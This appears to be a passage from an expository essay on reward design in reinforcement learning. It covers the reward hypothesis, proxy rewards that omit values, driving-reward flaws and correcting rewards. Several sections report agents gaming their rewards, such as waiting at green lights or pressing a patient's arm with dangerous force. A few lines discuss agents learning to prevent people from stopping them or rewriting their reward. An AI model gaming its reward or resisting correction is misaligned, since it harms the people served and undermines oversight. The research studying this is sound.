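- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
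- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference meets the first four conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function u. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the designer can set the reward for a step t after history h to the change in utility it brings, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, but computing them may require a perfect memory.

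The fifth condition makes a Markov reward possible. For histories A and B, it requires

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

where (t, A) is step t followed by A. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of step t alone, this becomes

u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

which is the familiar sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward of this form if and only if it meets all five conditions. Their theorem now has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The remaining dispute is about whether every reasonable goal meets the conditions.

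The example of the two neighbours violates the fifth condition. A long visit to Ben is better than a short one if the visit to Ada was short, but worse if the visit to Ada was long. Multiplying by a factor that is never negative can shrink the difference in value between the two visits to Ben to zero, but can't reverse it.

The discount factor in this theorem can vary from step to step, which allows for more goals than a fixed one. For example, suppose the agency is averse to risk and values a total of G points at 1 − e^(−kG), for some positive k, so that each extra point matters less. If a step earns x points, then

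1 − e^(−k(x + G)) = (1 − e^(−kx)) + e^(−kx) (1 − e^(−kG))

A step that earns x points has reward 1 − e^(−kx) and discount factor e^(−kx). As long as no step earns negative points, this kind of risk aversion requires no memory.

Critics point out that people often break these conditions, as experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about how to express goals, not how people behave when they pursue them.

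### Goals with a limit

A constrained MDP has several reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one while keeping the expected totals of the others within limits. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) suggests that most real problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective.

Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. The following example has the same structure as theirs but uses invented numbers. An agency plans each morning and afternoon as packed or relaxed. It wants to maximise the average number of visits while keeping average spare minutes at or above zero, with overtime counted as negative spare minutes.

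| The day's plan | Visits | Spare minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves packed | 12 | −20 |
| One half packed, one relaxed | 9 | 5 |
| Both halves relaxed | 6 | 30 |

Plan A is a coin toss between a mixed day and a relaxed one, with averages of 7.5 visits and 17.5 spare minutes. Plan B is a packed day. The agency prefers A because B breaks the limit. If a second coin toss replaces the chosen plan with a relaxed day half the time, A averages 6.75 visits, and B averages 9 visits with 5 spare minutes. Both are then within the limit, so the agency's preference switches to B, even though both plans were mixed with the same third option.

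Continuity fails too. A mixed day is better than a relaxed day, which is better than a packed one, but no gamble between a mixed day and a packed day is exactly as good as a relaxed day. If the chance of the mixed day is below 80%, the gamble breaks the limit and is worse than a relaxed day. At 80% or above, it averages at least 9 visits and is better than a relaxed day.

The best permitted policy is to pack 60% of half-days, for an average of 9.6 visits a day and no overtime. Replacing the limit with a fixed value for spare time cannot make this policy better than all the others. If a spare minute is worth λ visits, a packed half-day is worth 6 − 10λ and a relaxed one 3 + 15λ. When λ is below 0.12, the agent packs every half-day and breaks the limit. When λ is above 0.12, it keeps every half-day relaxed and makes only 6 visits a day. When λ is exactly 0.12, every plan has the same value.

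Bowling and colleagues accept that constrained MDPs are more expressive, but object that goals of this kind can conflict with an agent's lived experience. The objection is persuasive when applied to a single day. If the coin has landed on the packed plan, the agency will run over by 20 minutes, and the relaxed day that might have happened doesn't help the worker who stays late. An agent that considered only the outcomes still open to it would want to change the plan.

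The argument is less persuasive for an annual overtime budget, because the other days actually happen. A defender can then treat the whole year as the outcome, give low utility to any year that exceeds the budget, and include the overtime worked so far in the state. This satisfies the first four conditions. It also replaces a limit on average overtime across possible years with a limit on overtime in each actual year, which is probably what the agency wanted.

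### Risk and competing objectives

Some attitudes to risk are harder to express than the diminishing returns described earlier. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for the variance of that total. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses an action that pays 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero. If the penalty is four times the variance, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

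A policy that can't remember the first result can't choose the opposite one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and fix it by adding the result to the state. This produces the right behaviour but misdescribes the goal. To make the agent choose 0 after receiving 1, the reward must be higher for a history with a total of 1 than for one with a total of 2, but anyone with the original goal would prefer a certain 2 to a certain 1. The goal also violates independence, because it involves variance, which depends on the whole lottery.

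Their example of competing objectives is an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They reply that several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but only by violating at least one of the five conditions. A taxi that gives safety absolute priority violates continuity, because no saving in time could make up for even the smallest extra risk. It would never drive, since every trip carries some risk. People who say that safety comes first usually mean that it should have a very large weight, which a single reward can express.

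That reply doesn't cover every case. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves a problem with the same structure as the two-neighbours example by using two rewards, each with a minimum. In the neighbours' case, a long visit earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and a short visit earns 0 on both. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of long visits must lie between 2 and 8. If the worker alternates between Ada and Ben for ever and γ is 0.9, that number is 10 when every visit is long and 0 when every visit is short. It is about 5.3 when only Ada gets long visits and 4.7 when only Ben does. Only these last two policies, the acceptable ones, fall within the limits, so the rewards pick them out without any memory.

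Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. A policy that randomises can meet the limits and still be unacceptable. A worker who tosses a coin at every door has an expected count of 5, well within the limits, but on half of her rounds she gives a long visit to both neighbours or to neither.

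### Other languages for goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest thinking of reward as a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents, just as a sentence describes a state of affairs. Languages for expressing goals can then be compared by what they can express and how easy they are to work with. One practical advantage of reward is that it allows dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, as in the home-care example solved by hand. The table gives some of Abel and Ho's assessments, with examples added.

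| Goal language | Example for the agency | Dynamic programming? | Expressive power compared with Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | One point per completed visit | Yes | Same |
| Average reward | Most visits per day in the long run | Yes | Greater |
| Constrained | Most visits within an overtime limit | Yes | Greater |
| Lexicographic | Safety first, visits only to break ties | No | Greater |
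| Temporal logic | Never miss a dose | Yes | Greater |
| Satisficing | Nine visits are enough | Unknown | Greater |

Goal languages can't always be ranked by how much they can express. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them. For all 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first language can express every ranking of policies that the second can. In many pairs, each language can express some rankings of policies that the other can't.

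A temporal logic objective is a formula that is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and it ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. Suppose a worker has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a dose at each visit. Over an endless series of visits she will almost certainly miss one, so her policy scores 0 on "never miss a dose", while a perfect policy scores 1. Under discounted reward, such a tiny difference between policies changes the score only slightly. But a formula can't rank three guaranteed outcomes as best, middle and worst, because it has only two possible values. Average reward can also change sharply after a tiny change in policy, but it ignores anything that affects only a finite period, such as a disastrous first year.

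Three of the other languages can each express something that neither of these can, nor each other:

- A reward machine adds a memory with a finite number of settings to the reward. It could record the length of Ada's visit.
- An outer nonlinear reward applies a function to the expected total. It can require at least a 90% chance that the worker arrives by ten o'clock and give no credit for anything higher.
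- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions, for example to encourage variety.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language they studied is both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise. Some of the most expressive need a separate reward function for every possible transition, so a problem with 100 states and two actions would need 20,000 reward functions. Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the present state alone, and it assumes a constant discount factor, while Bowling and colleagues let the factor vary.

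*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to abolish reward. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on large planning problems. In one example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain pass and drink often enough to stay alive. A single value mixes all these concerns and would have to be recalculated if one of them changed. The proposed method instead records the probability of reaching each goal without violating a constraint, and combines these predictions into longer plans. People can read the predictions directly, which also helps with verification.

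Their central equation is closer to a reward than this suggests. The greatest probability of success from state x, written κ(x), satisfies

κ(x) = maxₐ [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

Here f₁ is the probability of succeeding now without violating a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that the task continues. The term f₁ acts as a reward and f₂ as a discount factor that varies from step to step, as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. A Markov reward can therefore express the probability of success as a goal. The method also breaks ties by choosing the fastest policy among those most likely to succeed, and no fixed weighting of speed against success reproduces that rule in every environment. Apart from this rule, the case against reward here is about computation and readability.

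### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness requires that every pair of options can be compared. The philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned whether this holds for all experiences, and Bowling and colleagues cite her discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility that does not assume completeness.

Having no preference between two options is different from judging them equally good, and a small improvement to one of them can show which is the case. Suppose a manager can't decide between an hour of company for Ada and a bath for Ben. If she judged them exactly equal, five extra minutes of company would settle the matter. If she still can't decide, she didn't judge them equal, and no single number for each option describes her view. A model could instead use a range of exchange rates between company and baths, and count her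 as preferring an option only if it does better at every rate in the range.

A defender can answer that the agent has to do something, and that the designer only needs a reward that agrees with the comparisons she does make. The reward can settle the other comparisons in any way. Abel and colleagues treat partial orderings like this. Gaps in a ranking can also leave the agent worse off. An agent that can't rank company against a bath might exchange 65 minutes of company for the bath, then the bath for 60 minutes of company, and so lose five minutes of company. It could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but it would then need to remember those options.

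Filling the gaps also has a drawback, because it settles questions the manager left open. If the reward values baths 1% more per minute than company, an agent that maximises it will spend every flexible minute on baths. A designer could limit the damage by having the agent refer such cases to a person, provided that the model includes asking as an action and gives the agent a way to recognise them.

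### Adding whatever is missing

Most of the repairs so far have added something to the state, such as Ada's visit, the first random payment or the year's overtime. If a designer may always add more, the hypothesis risks becoming true by definition. For any policy, even one that sends every worker to the wrong house, the designer could put the whole history into the state and give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would choose and 0 for any other. The policy would then maximise reward.

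The conditions on preferences can be treated the same way. Suppose there is time for one more long visit, and Ada and Ben have equal claims to it. The manager is indifferent between them but would rather toss a coin than pick one. This violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good options is no better than either. A defender of independence can reply that "Ada gets the visit after a fair toss" and "Ada gets the visit because the manager picked her" are different outcomes, and that listing them separately removes the violation. But the same reply can excuse someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, if "tea when coffee was available" counts as a different outcome from "tea when juice was available". If every such distinction is allowed, no pattern of choices can violate the conditions.

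One answer is to count a distinction only if it gives somebody a reason to care. The fairness of a coin toss seems to qualify, but the presence of juice on the menu usually doesn't. This restores some content to the conditions, but someone has to judge which reasons are good, and they can't derive that judgement from the mathematics of reward.

Bowling and colleagues respond differently to the reward that copies a policy. They want goals to come before any particular environment, so that working out how to achieve them requires intelligence. A designer who can write a reward for each correct action has already worked that out. They also treat the reward that depends on the whole history as a trivial case, since an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Their fifth condition makes the theorem nontrivial because it forbids the reward from depending on anything before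 the latest step.

A defender could also restate the hypothesis as a claim about how much has to be added to the state. "Exactly six of the twelve clients get a long visit" needs only a running count, with thirteen possible values. "No client gets two short visits in a row" needs one yes-or-no entry for each client, or 4,096 combinations. "Never repeat the same daily schedule" needs a list of every schedule used so far. Sutton's hypothesis would be a useful claim about human goals if most resembled the first two, but much less useful if many depended on the past in ways that no short summary could capture.

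## What happens to values the reward leaves out

Even if a reward could express an aim in full, designers may leave out parts of the aim that they forget or can't measure. The home-care reward counts completed visits and omits conversation. An agent given this reward might leave some time for conversation, or it might cut conversation to complete more visits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an agent will use up the omitted values to get more of the rewarded ones.

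### The model and its first theorem

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which a person values. Her utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how much of them the world can hold at once. C also rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more of a shared resource. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The agent receives a proxy utility that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and doesn't depend on the rest. The agent changes the world gradually, without breaking the constraint, and eventually maximizes the proxy.

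By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The home-care day with at least twelve clients waiting is an example of this, because every minute of conversation takes time from another visit. With only eight clients waiting, the agent has time for conversation without losing any reward.

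### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, to represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

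Suppose the first two attributes start at 3 and the last two at 6. Their squares then total 90, so some of the resource is unused. In the table, the agent first uses the unused part and then cuts diversity and well-being equally.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 20 |
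| Past the best | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, from 6 to 14.1. Utility also rises at first, and it stays above its starting level for more than half of the proxy's rise, so early results would give the designers little reason to worry.

Adding attributes to the proxy reduces the damage. If the proxy is the sum of J attributes, the process ends with a utility of 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. If utility starts at 18, omitting even one of the four attributes eventually lowers it. But if each attribute starts at 1, for a total utility of 4, optimizing any of these proxies would raise it.

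### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the recommendation example has a natural limit, because pushing an attribute below zero would make its square grow again and use up the resource. Theorem 2 concerns losses without such a limit. Its condition is that for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, which here means they all fit inside some finite box. A state changed far enough in any direction is then either infeasible or worth less than u.

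If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any level u, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof, which resembles the previous one, starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. Such a state exists by compactness. Lowering an omitted attribute from there frees enough resource to beat that score, so the agent moves to states with higher scores, all of which are worth less than u. If the condition fails, an agent can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

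For example, suppose an agency values visits, v, and its workers' rest, r, where negative r means too little rest and v + r can't exceed 10. If utility is v + r, the agency can keep trading rest for visits forever and stay at 10. The states worth 10 form an endless line, so the condition fails. If utility is instead −2⁻ᵛ − 2⁻ʳ, each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Five units of each then give a utility of −0.06, while fifteen visits and −5 units of rest give −32, and twenty visits and −10 units of rest give −1,024.

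### How far the premises hold

The theorems assume that the attributes compete, but many good things support one another. A worker who never rests will soon complete fewer visits, so an agent that predicts this has a reason to protect her rest even if the reward leaves it out. This holds only while rest affects visits within the agent's horizon. If the agency can replace an exhausted worker cheaply, the agent has little reason to protect her.

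Real attributes also have minimum values. For example, the conversation a client receives and the hours a worker sleeps can't fall below zero. The loss is therefore finite, though it may include someone's death.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most known cases in which an agent exploits a faulty objective are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best value obtainable from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does little harm. The second is the value obtained by a highly capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes, which they expect to be much lower. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.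 Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cross that threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. In the recommendation example, the right amount is where utility reaches 20, but the designer can't identify that point from the proxy score.

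Hard optimisation can also be harmless if the proxy's errors are small enough. The proxy can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether G or ξ more often takes extreme values. If G does, the highest-scoring options are mostly good. If ξ does, they score highly mostly because of large errors, and further selection can become useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the correlation between score and goal may vanish among the top options even as the goal approaches its maximum. The score then no longer distinguishes between the top options, but they are all nearly as good as possible.

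A proxy can also mention every attribute and still be wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this objection, which they credit to Neth, and prove results for other kinds of proxy. In one of their models, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of them. If people consider no state perfect, a single error can be catastrophic, because the agent might give the worst state the highest score. A railway junction with two switches has four states, one of which is a crash, so β must be below a quarter to rule this out. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and β must be below about 0.1%. If people considered 100 of those states perfect, β would only need to be below about 9.9%. These results show that a catastrophic proxy could satisfy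 the training guarantee, but not how likely training is to produce one.

Recommendation systems fit the model fairly well because attention is scarce, clicks are easy to count, and companies optimise continuously. But users who are unhappy enough can leave, which reduces revenue. The system may also change what users want, which the model doesn't allow for. Visit scheduling fits whenever time is short. A chess program doesn't fit, because winning is the whole aim.

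### Crashes against progress

Driving involves many competing values, and researchers have published enough driving rewards to compare. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They developed eight checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

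| Problem to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| The reward encourages a way of driving, not only good outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly do this |
| It ranks trips differently from people | 7 of 9 score a crash above staying parked |
| It accepts more risk than people would | All 9 do |
| Trained agents exploit a loophole | One racing agent always kept to the middle of the track |
| It omits an outcome that matters | Not counted |
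| It counts the same outcome twice | Not counted |
| The designers tuned it by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| The paper doesn't fully specify the problem | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Of the nine rewards for which this could be calculated, seven gave more points for progress than they deducted for the crash.

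The third check works out how many crashes a reward will trade for completed trips. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example with 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers give p = 5/6, or one crash for every five completed trips. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to change −50 to about −1,000,000.

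Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of nine published driving rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this comparison doesn't apply.

Low penalties can help an agent learn to drive. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty for crashing is too high, the agent may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also recommend keeping hints to the learner separate from the true reward. One safe way to give hints is to choose a function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless discounted trip, the intermediate terms cancel and the total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy from that start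 gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. With hints of this kind, an agent can't gain by driving in circles to collect points for progress.

More recent driving rewards still often have low penalties. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) finds that rewards commonly penalise a collision only when it happens, and that few penalise near misses. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward is +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Under these values alone, a trip with a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian would still have a positive expected reward. The full method aims to control rare risks, so its safety needn't depend only on these values.

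*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that fails the second check but trains a better driver. The agent earns one point for each percent of the route it completes, and offences such as speeding scale that score down. A collision ends the trip and deducts one more point. Crashing halfway therefore earns up to 49 points, while staying parked earns none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the deduction small so that it doesn't discourage an untrained agent from driving. The highest score still requires a full trip without offences.

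The researchers compared this simple reward with a popular older one that adds up terms for speed, position and direction. Some agents trained on the older reward waited at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned steady points. With more data in each training update, the driving score of agents trained on the older reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score of those trained on the simple reward rose from 21 to 38. Longer training raised the simple reward's result to 64. A reward can evidently be useful for training even if it would be a terrible standard for deciding whether a car is safe to release.

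### How people write rewards now

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. The participants had to choose the reward function that better matched an expert's ranking of the agent's behaviour. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked examples, they picked the one that led to better performance 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the expert, they succeeded 93% of the time.

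Without ties, the score is the number of pairs of outcomes that the reward ranks as the expert does, minus the number it ranks the other way, divided by the total. In the driving example, a person would probably rank a perfect trip first, then staying parked, then a 10% risk of crashing, then a certain crash. The reward reverses the middle two, so it matches the person's ranking on five of the six pairs and scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score is fairly high even though the one disagreement is about whether to drive with a 10% risk of crashing.

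In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on rewards from participants who saw the agreement score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the unaided participants' rewards. The groups had only five and six members, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants adjusted the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it. They started with eight suitable features, whereas a designer starting from scratch may miss one.

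In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a more systematic process. The designer asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, finds measurable outcomes for them, and sets the weights by choosing the better result in hypothetical pairs. The process assumes that every fundamental objective has a measurable stand-in, but good ones are difficult to find. In their example, they measure collisions by the car's peak acceleration or jerk, but a heavy car may slow down very little when it hits a pedestrian, so this measure could miss the harm.

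Language models now also write reward code. In the usual loop, a model proposes several rewards, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did badly on the benchmark's separate reward for patients' preferences.

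The same paper tested humanoid robots on walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The only two raters, who had both co-written the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the flaw was in the reward and not just in the training.

### Penalising side effects

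If the agent could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in utility. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 while the agent used up the slack. Utility would rise to 19.5, slightly below the best possible, without ever falling.

In practice, nobody can tell an agent to preserve attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for changing the world in general:

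reward − λ × distance from a baseline

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein propose penalising an agent for how far the world departs from what it would have been if the agent had never existed. This discourages unexpected damage but also counts every benefit as a change. If a client would have died without the agent's reminder to take her medicine, her survival adds to the penalty. A small penalty weight λ may permit serious harm, while a large one may make doing nothing the best policy. The measure of distance must also give weight to the right things, which brings back part of the original problem of specifying what matters.

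### Changing the reward as the world changes

People can also revise the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the first two are the ones to reward. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, so the optimization should stop.

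Theorem 3 guarantees that rewarding the J most sensitive attributes improves utility, but only near the current state and only if the agent doesn't waste resources. An agent that wastes resources could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. People also need to know the sensitivities and act before the agent has changed the world too much, and the agent must not prevent them from intervening. Regularly revising the reward, while forbidding the agent to affect attributes the reward leaves out, leads to the best state. Each round then rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, so that the agent trades one for the other.

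Revision depends on someone noticing what has changed. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out that a reward leaves out burdens that fall outside the modelled environment. For example, a car whose sensors cover only the road surface shifts the work of avoiding accidents onto pedestrians. They propose Reward Reports, which record what a system optimises, whom it affects and how it later changes. Such a report can help people remember why they chose a proxy, but someone still has to ask pedestrians how the system affects them.

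### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

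Suppose a home-care agency gave its scheduling agent a reward of 1 per completed visit when every visit lasted at least half an hour. The agency might have wanted as many visits as possible, or as many unhurried visits as possible. Both aims would have produced the same schedules at the time, so the agent can't tell from the reward which one the agency had. If five-minute visits later become possible, the two aims conflict. The agent should then ask the agency which it wants, or keep to schedules that do reasonably well under both.

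This works only if the true aim is among the candidates. If none of them accounts for loneliness, the agent can't become uncertain about it. The approach also assumes that designers choose well in familiar situations, which is doubtful given how the unaided participants did on the landing task. And an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may be of little use.

In a related approach, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it from people's comparisons of behaviour. When the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, training pulls the correction towards zero, but this pull weakens over time in case the written reward is worse than assumed. The correction can cover only what people noticed in the behaviour they compared.

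### Preferences already visible in the state

People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before an AI system arrives, so Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could infer their preferences from the state it finds the place in. Suppose a fragile ornament has stood in a client's busy hallway for a year. It would have had a 95% chance of surviving that long if people took care around it, and a 5% chance if nobody cared. An agent that began with even odds and finds the ornament intact should be 95% confident that somebody cares about it, even though the agent's reward leaves it out.

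Things that survive without effort provide no evidence of what people value. An ornament in a locked cabinet would probably be intact whether or not anyone valued it. The state of a home also doesn't always reflect a choice. A cold house may mean that the client can't afford heating, and an agent that took the temperature as her preference would keep her cold.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people, which leave gaps because of drafting mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce and because thinking through every case takes too much effort. In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward is incomplete in the same way. Courts, customs and concern for reputation fill many of the gaps in contracts. A care worker who finds a client on the floor will stay with her, even if the agency pays by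 the visit and the contract doesn't mention falls. A scheduling agent that maximises completed visits has none of these to fill the gaps in its reward unless someone supplies them.

These safeguards often fail even among people. Steven Kerr's 1975 management article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" describes such failures. Contracts can also settle in advance who will decide if something unlisted happens. The equivalent for an AI system is a right to stop it or rewrite its reward. This right is useful only if someone recognises the unlisted event in time and the agent hasn't learned that it gets more reward by preventing the intervention.

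## Possibilities the model does not contain

A decision model can have gaps that nobody has noticed, whereas people who sign an incomplete contract usually know it has gaps. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A man takes over an omelette from his wife, who has broken five good eggs into a bowl. He must use a sixth, unbroken egg now or waste it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequences in the table are Savage's, but the numbers are invented.

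| Act | Egg is good (80%) | Egg is rotten (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs wasted: 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7 | Five-egg omelette: 8 | 7.2 |

If the model leaves out salmonella, the saucer is the best choice. Now suppose the sixth egg came from a neighbour's hens and has a 4% chance of looking perfect while carrying salmonella, which leaves a 76% chance that it is good. Eating an infected egg would make the family ill, for a utility of −50. Inspection doesn't reveal salmonella, so the average utility falls to 5.6 for the bowl and 6.24 for the saucer. Throwing the egg away was the worst act, but it now has the highest average, 7.24. With these utilities, that is true whenever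 the chance of salmonella is above about 2.3%.

Savage deals with missing detail by adding it to the states. For example, if the man doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, the two states become four. This works for any question that somebody has thought to ask.

### Small worlds and the grand world

In principle, a person could plan for every contingency at once and make a single decision about how to live. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, since people can't even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they plan within what he calls a small world, which leaves out some of the distinctions in the complete "grand world". He could not give a general rule for choosing one, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

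The state "good" in the table neglects the distinction between clean and contaminated eggs. That would do no harm if the utilities were right. For the saucer, the correct utility of an egg that looks good is the average over both kinds:

(0.76 × 9 − 0.04 × 50) / 0.8 = 6.05

With 6.05 in place of 9, the two-state table also gives the saucer 6.24. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, credit the philosopher James Joyce with the general point that expected utility gives the same results at any level of detail, as long as the utility of each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the finer outcomes it covers. The man can't calculate 6.05 without thinking of salmonella, but he could learn it from experience. A cook with records of thousands of such meals would find an average close to 6.05 without knowing the reason, and could rely on it until the hens' health changed.

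Small worlds simplify consequences too. Savage describes Jones, who is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets the warm holiday he hopes for, and he will regret buying either car if a relative's illness brings a large bill. A small-world prize such as the convertible is therefore a gamble in the grand world, because its value depends on events the small world leaves out.

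For the probabilities in the small world to agree with those in the grand world, Savage requires that

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for all prizes f and f′, and for every small-world event B that has some chance of happening. In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better one prize is than another on average. A raffle normally meets this condition, because the winning number has no effect on what a car is worth.

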